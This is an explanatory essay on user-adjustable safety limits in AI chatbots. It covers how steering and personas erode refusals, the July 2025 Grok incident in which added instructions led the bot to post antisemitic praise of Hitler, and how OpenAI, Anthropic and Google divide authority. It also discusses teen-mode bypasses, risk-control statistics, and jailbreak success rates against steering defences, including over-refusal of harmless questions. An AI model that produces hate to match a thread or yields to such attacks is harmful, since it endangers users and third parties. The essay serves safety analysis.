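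The constraint protects only activations like those in the harmless sample. If that sample contains no African American English and no histories of slurs, the matrix could treat such texts as harmful. A developer could reduce the risk by adding them to the sample, which takes much less work than retraining a classifier.

AlphaSteer can't directly fix a style slider, because the slider is supposed to change the answers to harmless prompts. A developer could try reversing the constraint, so that a vector for brevity has no effect on harmful requests. The request for stolen card details would then get the model's normal refusal at its normal length.

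### Personas

Most users can't change a model's activations, but they can ask it to play a character. In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues found that assigning ChatGPT a persona, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, made its output more toxic, according to *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). They tested a model that is now several generations old, so their finding is evidence about how the problem was discovered rather than about today's ChatGPT.

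The closest thing to a recent replication is *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), which tested four Chinese models. Personas significantly changed how often the models refused and how toxic their answers were, and negative personas such as "a nasty person" increased toxicity. The refusal results are less certain because the classifier that counted refusals was trained on responses from only one of the four models.

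Personas can also make a model more polite. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave three models different levels of the traits in HEXACO, a standard scheme for describing human personality. Adjusting several of the traits lowered toxicity and bias. They suggest this as a way to control text that takes few resources. Unlike activation steering, it's available to anyone who can write a prompt.

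A rise in toxicity isn't always a failure of safety training. A novelist who asks for a nasty character may want the insults the model produces. But if a student asks for Muhammad Ali's view of boxing and gets abuse, the toxicity is an unrequested side effect of the persona. Researchers need to record what the user asked for to distinguish these cases.

### Grok in July 2025

Instructions can have the same effect in a product with millions of users. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

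xAI later published an explanation, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model began adding a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The company switched the bot off some 16 hours later. It said that the underlying language model had not caused the problem and that no other service using a Grok model was affected.

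xAI's engineers tested the added instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and they blamed three, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

The second instruction, to match the tone of a thread, would suit almost any chatbot in casual conversation, but in a thread full of hate it means writing more hate. xAI concluded that Grok had put matching the tone ahead of refusing. Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instruction gave X users some unintended control over how toxic Grok's replies were.

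This is xAI's account of its own failure, and it doesn't measure Grok's toxicity with and without each line. It may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too, so outsiders can't tell how much each change mattered. Still, both changes were to instructions, and the harm appeared within days of the weekend change and within hours of the other.

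The company's safeguards included testing Grok's instructions before release, but an update elsewhere in the software changed the text that the model received. To prevent this, a deployer has to test and log the complete prompt that reaches the model, including anything other programs add.

### From small models to large ones

The best evidence that steering makes models less safe comes from studies of fixed steering vectors, where researchers could count harmful answers with the vector on and off. The evidence on prompts is weaker. The persona studies mainly concern toxic language, which may have little to do with whether a model will help with a crime, and the Grok case has no controlled comparison. The vector results also can't show that typing "answer in JSON" is as risky as using a JSON vector, because prompts and vectors change the model's activations differently.

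The learned correction removed all or most of the average loss of safety from fixed vectors in three models. For personas, *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* includes a framework for reducing toxicity, which its authors plan to extend to more models. xAI responded by deleting the instructions, which works for a deployer's own text but not for personas that users write.

The steering experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, while the leading commercial models are probably far larger. Experiments on small models can show that the problem exists and suggest a cause, but they can't show how large it is in a system with different training and additional filters. There is also little reason to assume that the problem disappears with size. In the Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, a given overlap with the refusal direction affected safety more at 32 billion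 parameters than at 7 or 14 billion, but one model family across that range is too little evidence to predict what happens in a much larger model. Sheng and colleagues also say they don't know whether AlphaSteer works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

The developers of closed models can run these tests themselves because they have access to the activations. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes. Repeating them is practical when a developer chooses one setting for everybody, but three sliders with ten positions each give users 1,000 combinations. Li and Kasneci corrected and tested one vector at a time, so their results don't show whether several corrected vectors remain safe when a user turns them all up at once.

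## Who may change which limits in today's products?

A company can test fewer combinations of settings if it decides in advance who may change which ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do this in long public documents that rank the people who give instructions to their models. Google does much of it with a menu of filter settings. All three reserve some limits for themselves and let deployers change many of the others, so what a user can change depends largely on the deployer.

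### Three ways to divide authority

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. (OpenAI's "developers" are the deployers.)

Each rule in the Spec has a level. Root-level rules come only from the Spec itself, and neither deployers nor users can override them. Users can override user-level principles by explicitly asking for something else. For guidelines, the context of a conversation can be enough to override them. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October revision left this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

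Users can lift the limits on much abusive language. If a user asks to be roasted, OpenAI wants the model to put that request above the company's policy against abuse, which has lower authority. Users can't override the rule against helping someone make a bomb. But OpenAI's Model Spec governs only what the model writes. A good roast would probably get a high toxicity score, so a deployer that runs a separate filter may still block a reply that the Spec allows.

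*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model and calls deployers "operators". Operators can loosen some of Claude's defaults within Anthropic's usage policies, for instance to allow violence in a fiction app. They can also restrict defaults, or pass permissions on to users, but no more than operators have themselves. Users can adjust some defaults too, for example by asking for crude language.

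A few hard constraints apply no matter who is asking. Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack, and it should refuse the relevant information even to someone who is probably a vaccine researcher, because the harm would be too great if that person turned out to be an attacker. Anthropic leaves most other limits to the model's judgment. For example, it doesn't want Claude to write highly discriminatory jokes, but it presents this as one consideration to weigh.

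Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, so the company saves them for the highest stakes. As a result, users can't look up which jokes are allowed and have to ask the model for one to find out.

Google's documentation for the Gemini API, which lets other companies' programs use Google's models, describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Like Perspective's scores, these ratings don't measure severity. The deployer can choose the rating at which blocking starts or turn the filter off. The deployer can't turn off other protections, such as those against content that endangers children.

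Google offered adjustable filters with an older model, PaLM 2, and outside researchers soon tested the model's safeguards. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues gave PaLM 2 stereotypes about 1,266 identity groups and repeatedly asked it to make them more toxic. The model produced racist, antisemitic and homophobic text.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
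|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer sets | The Model Spec and the level of each rule | The constitution and more specific guidelines | The categories and the classifiers |
| A deployer can change | Defaults, within OpenAI's boundaries | Defaults, and how far users may change them | The blocking level in four categories |
| A user can change | User-level principles and guidelines, subject to the deployer's instructions | Some defaults, unless the operator rules it out | Whatever the deployer's product offers |
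| Nobody can unlock | Hard rules, such as the one against help with bombs | Hard constraints, such as the one on bioweapons | Blocks on content that endangers children |

The last row describes what customers can't do, but the developer can still rewrite its own document. In the October revision, OpenAI moved a principle about controlling the unwanted effects of a model's actions from the root level to the user level, so users may now override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* praises Anthropic's document for its detail and openness, and observes that it generally puts the company's own interests ahead of those of operators and users.

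The OpenAI and Anthropic documents also describe intended behaviour, which a model may fail to show. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's concession that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude. A Gemini setting is more mechanical, in that the filter will reliably block whatever it rates as "high", but the rating may be wrong.

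### Why app users get fewer settings

In ChatGPT or the Claude app, the company that trained the model is also the deployer. A user of the app can make requests in the conversation but can't take over the deployer's role. If the same person opens an API account and writes the standing instructions, they have a deployer's permissions with the same model.

The difference is clearest at Google. A program can include the four Gemini settings in its API request, but the Gemini app has nowhere to enter them. Google has also shown the settings in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, so a novelist who knows about AI Studio can loosen a filter that a novelist using the app can't see. Neither has proved anything about their age or intentions. Their access depends on technical knowledge, which is a poor guide to who can be trusted with violent or abusive text.

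ChatGPT has a content setting called "Reduce sensitive content". It is on by default for teenagers, who can't turn it off. Parents who link their account to their child's can manage some settings, so a parent may be able to change limits that the child can't.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI nearly gave adults more choice in its own app. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults. He said the company was confident it could keep minors out, and presented the plan as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI scheduled the feature for December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

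Part of the trouble was technical. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data with sexual content, the models also wrote about illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. This resembles the side effects of steering a model's style. OpenAI couldn't create an adult mode just by raising a filter's threshold, because the model also had to learn to write explicit text without including illegal scenarios.

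OpenAI's advisers had a different objection, that explicit chats could lead to unhealthy emotional attachment. One said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan. At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for contributing to users' deaths. One came from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025.

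Some employees doubted that the feature suited OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw little profit in it compared with the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product.

The age check was also unreliable. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of demanding proof from everyone. The Decoder reports that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would have been treated as adults. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general. Both outlets draw on the *Financial Times*, so these may be two versions of one figure, or both may be correct because they describe different groups.

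### A stricter ChatGPT for teenagers

Meanwhile, OpenAI was tightening the rules for younger users. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces the principles for users aged 13 to 17 that the company added to the Model Spec in December 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

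OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists stronger default protections on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. A study mode also guides students through a problem instead of giving them the answer.

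The harshest criticism has come from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families. In October 2026, the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, using the same ones before and after the launch.

Some of the protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Others didn't:

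- ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the cases in which it should have referred a teenager to crisis support.
- On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on such subjects.
- Teenagers could leave the study mode their parents had scheduled by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message.
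- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

The last finding seems to contradict OpenAI's promise to place anyone who says they are a teenager in the teen version, though the company may mean only those who say so at registration. The institute's tests also can't separate the effects of the launch from those of any other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT that summer. The institute's funders include makers of some products it reviews, but it says that it alone controls its findings.

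These failures concern different kinds of limit. A product can filter explicit text perfectly and still fail to detect that a teenager is suicidal, because detection requires the system to take action rather than withhold text. Stricter content rules wouldn't fix the missing alerts.

### Should adults be able to unlock more?

The basic argument for letting adults choose is that it respects their autonomy. OpenAI aimed in its *Model Spec* (2025) to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". An adult's decision to read a brutal war story alone at home seems to fit that description.

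A critic can reply that people may ask for things in the moment that they wouldn't choose after some thought. Askell and colleagues partly accept this, and consider it fine for people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. The October 2026 Model Spec, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, lets the model raise consequences a user may have overlooked. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The user still makes the choice, but may occasionally get a warning.

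Supporters of adult choice also point out that much of the text companies block is legal. A company doesn't have to write everything the law allows, though, and the engineers' trouble with illegal scenarios suggests that even a company willing to allow legal text may struggle to keep illegal material out. However, The Next Web notes that smaller and less closely watched companies already sell AI-generated adult content, and some of the users OpenAI turns away will presumably go to them.

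Filters also block some speech by mistake, such as the history of the word "queer". Looser settings would let more of it through, but an adult mode is an odd remedy because this history isn't adult content. A 15-year-old may need it for school, and a 40-year-old shouldn't have to prove their age to read it. Correcting the classifier, or the policy of a guard model, would help both.

Protecting minors is the strongest reason for firm defaults. Separate versions for teenagers and adults could protect minors without restricting everyone else, but only if providers can tell the two groups apart. Strict defaults can also harm teenagers, such as a gay 16-year-old who has questions about relationships or sexual health and nobody at home to ask. OpenAI says its teen protections preserve the ability to learn and explore, which is harder to test than whether the chatbot refuses explicit roleplay.

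The worry about emotional dependence also applies to adults, so an age check doesn't resolve it, and neither does a toxicity filter. "I missed you today" would score close to zero, but it might deepen an unhealthy attachment. However, the evidence for a permanent ban on explicit chats was thin, since OpenAI itself thought the effects needed long-term research. The company's teen version reminds users to take breaks and that they are talking to an AI. It could also address dependence directly in adults by giving them the same reminders in a product that allowed explicit text.

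Harm to third parties is the hardest problem with letting adults choose their own limits. Checking the user's age doesn't protect someone like the classmate in the earlier example, who never agreed to the user's settings. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should give weight to the interests of people outside the conversation, although it doesn't act on their behalf. Defenders of adult choice can reply that most private requests have no such victim, and that a rule against abusing real people would block far less than a limit on offensive words. Guard models could apply that rule, but they would make mistakes, especially when users disguise a real target as a character in a story.

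### What happens to the errors

When a company gives adults looser filters, it blocks fewer of their harmless texts, but it can also misjudge who is an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, so 100 million minors would be about a tenth of them. If a system misjudged the age group of 10% of all users and 12% of minors, then among 1,000 users it would treat 12 of the 100 minors as adults and 88 of the 900 adults as minors.

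| | Treated as adults | Treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 12 | 88 |
| 900 adults | 812 | 88 |

Half of the people in the teen version would be adults. As with toxic replies, this happens because the system is looking for a small group. The company could choose a more cautious cutoff to catch more of the 12 minors, but it would misplace more adults. If it mistook 20% of the 900 adults for minors, for example, 180 would be in the wrong version.

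An age error also lasts longer than a toxicity error. If a toxicity filter misjudges a reply, the user loses only that reply, but if a company misjudges a user's age, the wrong limits apply to every conversation until someone corrects the mistake. According to Nerds Chalk, ChatGPT applies the teen protections when it is unsure of a user's age and lets adults confirm theirs later. The adults can therefore correct the error, but the 12 minors have no reason to report it.

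The age check doesn't correct the toxicity classifier's errors. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless texts in African American English, adults with a looser threshold will see more of those texts, but teenagers who speak the dialect will still lose them. Adults who speak it will lose them too if the system mistakes them for minors.

Both ways of establishing age require users to give up some privacy. OpenAI's age prediction uses the account's age, the times it is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. To find minors, the system has to analyse everyone, including adults who are happy with the default limits. It might also misclassify an adult as a minor because of innocent habits, such as a teacher who asks about homework every evening.

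Proof of identity is more accurate, but it can connect a legal name to an account that holds private conversations. Someone who hasn't told their family that they are gay may prefer a blocked answer to uploading a passport. A company could reduce this risk by having an outside service check the document and report only whether the user is an adult. The user would then have to trust two companies to delete data they no longer need.

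A document can prove a user's age, but other permissions depend on claims that are much harder to check, such as a user's statement that they are a nurse and need to know about dangerous doses. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* argues that people will discover which claims get them an answer and tell others, so a rule for such cases has to work even when users know what it is. The essay would accept a long chat history in which the user credibly comes across as a nurse, because that takes effort to fake, but not a bare claim in the first message. The service can use that evidence only if it stores and consults past conversations. A real nurse who deletes their chats for privacy, or who has just opened an account, would get the same answer as an impostor.

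## Which safety guarantees can survive user control?

After a company decides who may loosen a limit, it still needs to know what it can promise about the replies those people will see. Researchers use "guarantee" for at least three different promises. The first is about which outputs anyone can reach, for example that no allowed message leads from a given starting prompt to a toxic reply. The second is about how often a classifier labels outputs toxic. The third, which is the one most people care about, is about real harm, such as how often a reply helps someone commit a crime.

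A filter that blocks every reply scoring 0.7 or more meets the classifier promise, because no user sees a reply with such a score. But it can still let toxic replies through. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, the filter caught only 90 of the 100 toxic ones, so users saw the other 10.

Guarantees about reachable outputs have the same weakness, because a classifier decides which outputs count as toxic. Both kinds of guarantee also hold only for the inputs in the test, a limit that *GenCtrl* states for its own bounds. A new slider adds inputs that no earlier test included, so it needs a new test. A bound on real harm would require evidence about what people do after reading a text. Human readers' judgments of the text are the closest substitute that anyone can measure at scale.

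### How many samples a rare harm takes

When a test of many attributes would be too large, *GenCtrl* recommends dividing outputs into just two categories, safe and unsafe. For 95% confidence, its formula for the number of conversations from one starting prompt then becomes

*m* ≥ log(0.05 / 2) / log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the rarest category that the test must find.

| Rarest category to find | Conversations needed |
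|---|---|
| 5% | 72 |
| 0.1% | 3,688 |
| One in a million | About 3.7 million |

If none of the 72 conversations ends in an unsafe reply, the tester can be 95% confident that random inputs produce unsafe replies less than 5% of the time. That is a weak assurance, since even at a rate of one in a million, a service that writes 100 million replies a day would produce about 100 unsafe ones each day.

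A safety guarantee must also cover harmful outputs that even one starting prompt can lead to, whereas the controllable set contains only outputs that every starting prompt can lead to. A tester could draw a new starting prompt for each conversation, but this bounds only the average risk, so a rare prompt that always leads to abuse could go unnoticed.

Determined users do not behave like random inputs. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing abuse, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. A user who learns from each failure will probably need fewer attempts.

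### When testing the loosest setting is enough

Some settings need only one test. Suppose users can choose any threshold *τ* up to a fixed limit *τ*ₘₐₓ, and the system shows replies that score below *τ*. Every reply that a stricter setting shows would also appear at the loosest setting, so

P(harmful and score < *τ*) ≤ P(harmful and score < *τ*ₘₐₓ)

If at most 1% of all replies are both harmful and shown at the loosest setting, the same limit holds at every stricter setting. This is true no matter how inaccurate the classifier is, and even if users change their threshold for every reply.

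The bound limits the harmful replies shown as a share of all replies, including blocked ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, the loosest setting shows 900, of which 9 are harmful, and a stricter one shows 500, of which 8 are harmful. The stricter setting shows fewer harmful replies, but their share of what the user sees rises from 1% to 1.6% because almost all the additional replies it blocks are harmless.

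The argument also works for several filters at once. Setting all four Gemini filters to their loosest level shows everything that any other combination would. The argument fails if users can change how a single score weighs different attributes. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the score is a weighted average of profanity and threat. A reply that scores 0.1 for profanity and 0.8 for threat gets 0.45 with equal weights, so the system blocks it. If the user gives profanity 90% of the weight, the same reply gets 0.17 and appears. A reply with 0.6 for profanity and 0.1 for threat gets 0.35 with equal weights and appears, but the user's weights raise it to 0.55 and the system blocks it. Neither setting shows everything that the other does, so a test of one doesn't cover the other.

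Chien and colleagues' recourse system passes this check only if it still scores longer phrases that contain an approved phrase. Its algorithm does not specify whether it does. If it skips them, a user who approved "queer people" could also let through a longer hostile phrase that scores 0.9, and so move the fixed limit.

Even a simple threshold can affect later replies. Participants in the pilot reworded their questions after a block, so a strict setting can lead to conversations that never arose when the deployer tested the loosest setting. The comparison between settings is certain only for a given reply at a given point in a conversation.

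### Settings that change the text itself

A style slider changes which replies exist, so none of its positions is the loosest. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies in each of two styles, and the filter relies heavily on rude words:

| | Harmful replies written | Blocked | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt style | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Polite style | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The polite style produces less harm, but three times as much harm reaches the user. With several sliders, the deployer can't test each one separately and add up the results, because a combination may cause harm that no slider causes alone.

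Testing every combination is possible but requires many replies. If a tester examines *n* replies at each of *K* settings, the chance of finding nothing harmful when at least one setting has a harm rate of *p* or more is at most *K*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. For one setting, 2,995 clean replies are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Three sliders with ten positions each give 1,000 combinations, and showing the same for all of them at once takes 9,899 clean replies per combination, or about 9.9 million in total. The sample for each combination only about triples, so the total is large mainly because the tester generates new text for all 1,000 combinations. A deployer can avoid this when settings affect only the filter, since it can apply every setting to the same replies.

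A deployer can also offer fewer settings. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a method that takes a maximum risk and returns a set of generation settings certified to stay below it. A product could let users choose any of those settings. However, a guard model defines the risk, so the certificate covers only risk as that model measures it.

### What the fixed limit should measure

A toxicity score is a poor measure of legal liability, one of the risks that Chien and colleagues wanted their fixed limit to cover. A false claim that a named dentist has lost her licence could be defamatory, but it would probably score close to zero because it contains no rude words. A legal joke full of swearing might score 0.9, so any threshold low enough to block the false claim would also block the joke.

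Whether a sentence is acceptable also depends on the setting. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic at work but acceptable in historical research.

A better design would use separate classifiers for threats, assistance with crimes and other severe harms, with limits that only the deployer can change. Users could still adjust their toxicity threshold, but a reply would have to pass every check to appear. Testing the loosest toxicity threshold would still cover the stricter ones because the other limits stay fixed.

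The deployer then has to choose thresholds for these classifiers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a cautious rule that sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example in a dataset, so the classifier misses none of them. A new harmful text of the same kind may still score lower. With *n* harmful examples in the dataset, the chance of this is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or 1% for 99 examples. The dataset gives no such bound for a new kind of harm.

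Another possible measure is the risk in text the model hasn't yet written. *ProbGuard* (2026) introduces a guard that uses the model's next-token probabilities to estimate how likely the rest of a reply is to be unsafe. Its developers calibrated it by sampling many continuations. The guard could stop a reply early but, like a toxicity score, its estimate doesn't measure severity. For example, a 10% chance of usable bomb instructions is worse than a 90% chance of a crude joke, despite the lower probability.

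### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

Statistical risk control chooses a threshold from labelled examples, so that the expected risk stays below a target. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give a simple version of the rule. Suppose a deployer wants at most 1% of all replies to be both harmful and shown. It has people label *n* = 999 replies that played no part in training the classifier, and then picks the highest threshold for which

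(harmful replies shown + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.01

| Threshold | Harmful replies shown | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1.5% |

The rule selects 0.7. Adding 1 counts the next, unlabelled reply as if it were harmful and shown, which corrects for the limited sample size. The deployer can make 0.7 the fixed limit and let users choose any stricter threshold.

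This result is an average over all the samples the deployer might have drawn. An unlucky sample could contain too few harmful replies and make the threshold too loose. A stricter version replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence limit. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 0.8% at a threshold of 0.5, but could be as high as 1.2% at 0.6. A deployer that wants 95% confidence in this particular calibration would therefore have to choose 0.5.

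Schirmer and colleagues used both versions to monitor conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. After each turn, Llama Guard estimated the probability that the conversation so far was safe, and the monitor raised an alarm as soon as the estimate fell below a threshold. Calibrating the threshold limited false alarms as intended, but the monitor caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations. On another dataset, with a classifier trained for that data, it caught nearly all the unsafe conversations. A bound on false alarms does not limit misses, so the deployer has to decide which error it is promising to limit.

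### Bounds on the worst replies

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied similar methods to a chatbot's standing instructions. It compared 20 candidate instructions on 3,500 user queries. An instruction passed if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of its replies would score 0.05 or less on the Detoxify toxicity classifier. The instruction that produced the most helpful replies failed, but the method found another that passed. The guarantee covers all the approved instructions at once, so users could safely choose among them, at least by this measure.

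But the measure ignores the worst 7.5% of replies, however toxic they are. Suppose readers rate 950 of 1,000 replies at 0 and the other 50 at 0.8. The average rating is 0.04 and the 92.5th-percentile rating is 0, but the worst tenth of replies average 0.4.

Chen and colleagues bound this last quantity, known as the conditional value at risk. Their system generates several replies to each prompt and keeps those that score below a threshold on a machine classifier. It chooses the threshold using human ratings of the worst reply it kept for each prompt, so the bound holds whichever one the user picks. The bound also holds if the classifier often disagrees with people, though the model may then need more attempts or decline to answer more often.

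This ties the guarantee more closely to real harm, because people's judgments define the risk. In the experiment, however, Detoxify replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the machine classifier. The bound held, which supports the statistics but is not evidence about human readers. The paper's introduction also promises guarantees for finite samples, but the theorem for its main method is exact only in the limit of infinite sample size. Two more conservative versions do have guarantees that hold for finite samples.

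A user could also defeat the bound by asking for more replies. The team sampled 40 replies per prompt, and someone who keeps pressing "regenerate" will eventually see replies that the calibration didn't cover.

The newest work extends these bounds to the guard's own instructions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) introduces methods that search for a guard prompt and certify its risk from a finite sample. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information and text written to override the model's instructions. If a user adds a personal exception to a certified prompt, the certificate no longer applies, because nobody has measured the risk of the new wording.

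### Keeping activations inside a permitted region

Instead of checking finished replies, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, put the limit inside the model. At each of the layers they steer, a probe multiplies the activation *h* by a list of weights *w* and converts the sum into a toxicity score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a limit *p*, the program adds the smallest correction that brings it back to *p*:

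*u* = [ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − *w*·*h*] *w* / |*w*|²

For example, if *w* = (1, 2) and *h* = (3, 1), then *w*·*h* = 5 and the probe's score is 0.993. With a limit of 0.5, the logarithm is 0 and the correction is (−1, −2). The new activation, (2, −1), scores exactly 0.5. An activation already within the limit does not change.

This guarantees only the probe's score. Guaranteeing the text as well would require the probe to classify every activation the model could reach correctly, and the toxicity probes were only about 90% accurate. In the experiments, lower limits steadily reduced the share of toxic continuations but never eliminated them. Skifstad and colleagues criticise LiSeCo for correcting each layer without predicting the effect on later ones, which can lead to unnecessarily large changes.

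*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, so the permitted region can have a curved boundary. Its theorem is weaker than LiSeCo's in one respect, because it guarantees only that an activation outside the region will move towards it, whereas LiSeCo moves the activation to the boundary immediately. The proof also assumes that activations change in a simple, predictable way from one token to the next. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the learned boundary being right and doesn't extend to the generated text.

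In their tests, how well steering blocked attacks depended heavily on the inputs. They trained the boundary on nine known types of adversarial prompt, then tested it on new harmful requests. They also tested it on an adaptive attack they had left out of the training, which searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before and after steering.

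| | Known attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% |

Judged only on known attacks, Gemma would look perfectly safe, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time. (That result varied a great deal between runs.)

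Tran and colleagues point out that a deployer can adjust the steering strength while the model runs. Users shouldn't have this control, because at a tenth of the normal strength, 57% of adaptive attacks on Qwen succeeded. At 100 times the normal strength, only 3% did, but the model refused 77% of harmless test questions, up from 29%. Even at normal strength, Qwen's score on a mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that steering preserves the model's abilities. Several competing methods caused a similar drop.

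### When users, conversations and language change

Statistical risk control assumes that future prompts resemble the ones in the calibration sample. User settings can undermine this assumption because they influence which users send which prompts. Suppose 90% of conversations use the default setting and 10% use the loosest, and that harmful replies appear in 0.2% of the first group and 5% of the second. The overall rate is 0.68%, which is below a target of 1%. If the loosest setting's share grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 1.64%, although neither group's rate has changed. It would be safer to calibrate on people who choose the loosest setting than on the average user.

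Zollo and colleagues tested what happens when attackers replace ordinary users. A bound calibrated on ordinary queries put the median toxicity score at no more than 0.00078, but the median was 0.00083 on queries from people trying to provoke harm, so the bound failed. When the team corrected for the change in queries, they got a bound of 0.01541, which held but was almost 19 times the actual median. All of these scores are tiny, and a median is a poor guide to the most toxic output an attacker can get. The correction also requires a sample of the new queries, which a deployer can't collect for an attack that nobody has discovered yet.

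Small risks add up in long conversations. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 can be as high as 5%. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on whole conversations and counting an alarm at any turn against the limit. Conversations longer than those in the sample still need a new calibration, because each extra turn is another chance for an error. Steering may also become less effective, as Cheng and Amo Alonso noticed that LiSeCo worked less well when the text already had the unwanted property.

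They also tested LiSeCo on unfamiliar kinds of text, using probes meant to make the models answer English prompts in Spanish. The table shows the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the output was Spanish.

| | Familiar text | European Parliament | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.889 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.913 | 0.607 | 0.287 |

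The method forces the steered activations to satisfy the probes, so the guarantee about activations still held for Gemma even when much of its output wasn't Spanish. The experiment didn't cover toxicity, but a toxicity probe could fail the same way on an unfamiliar dialect.

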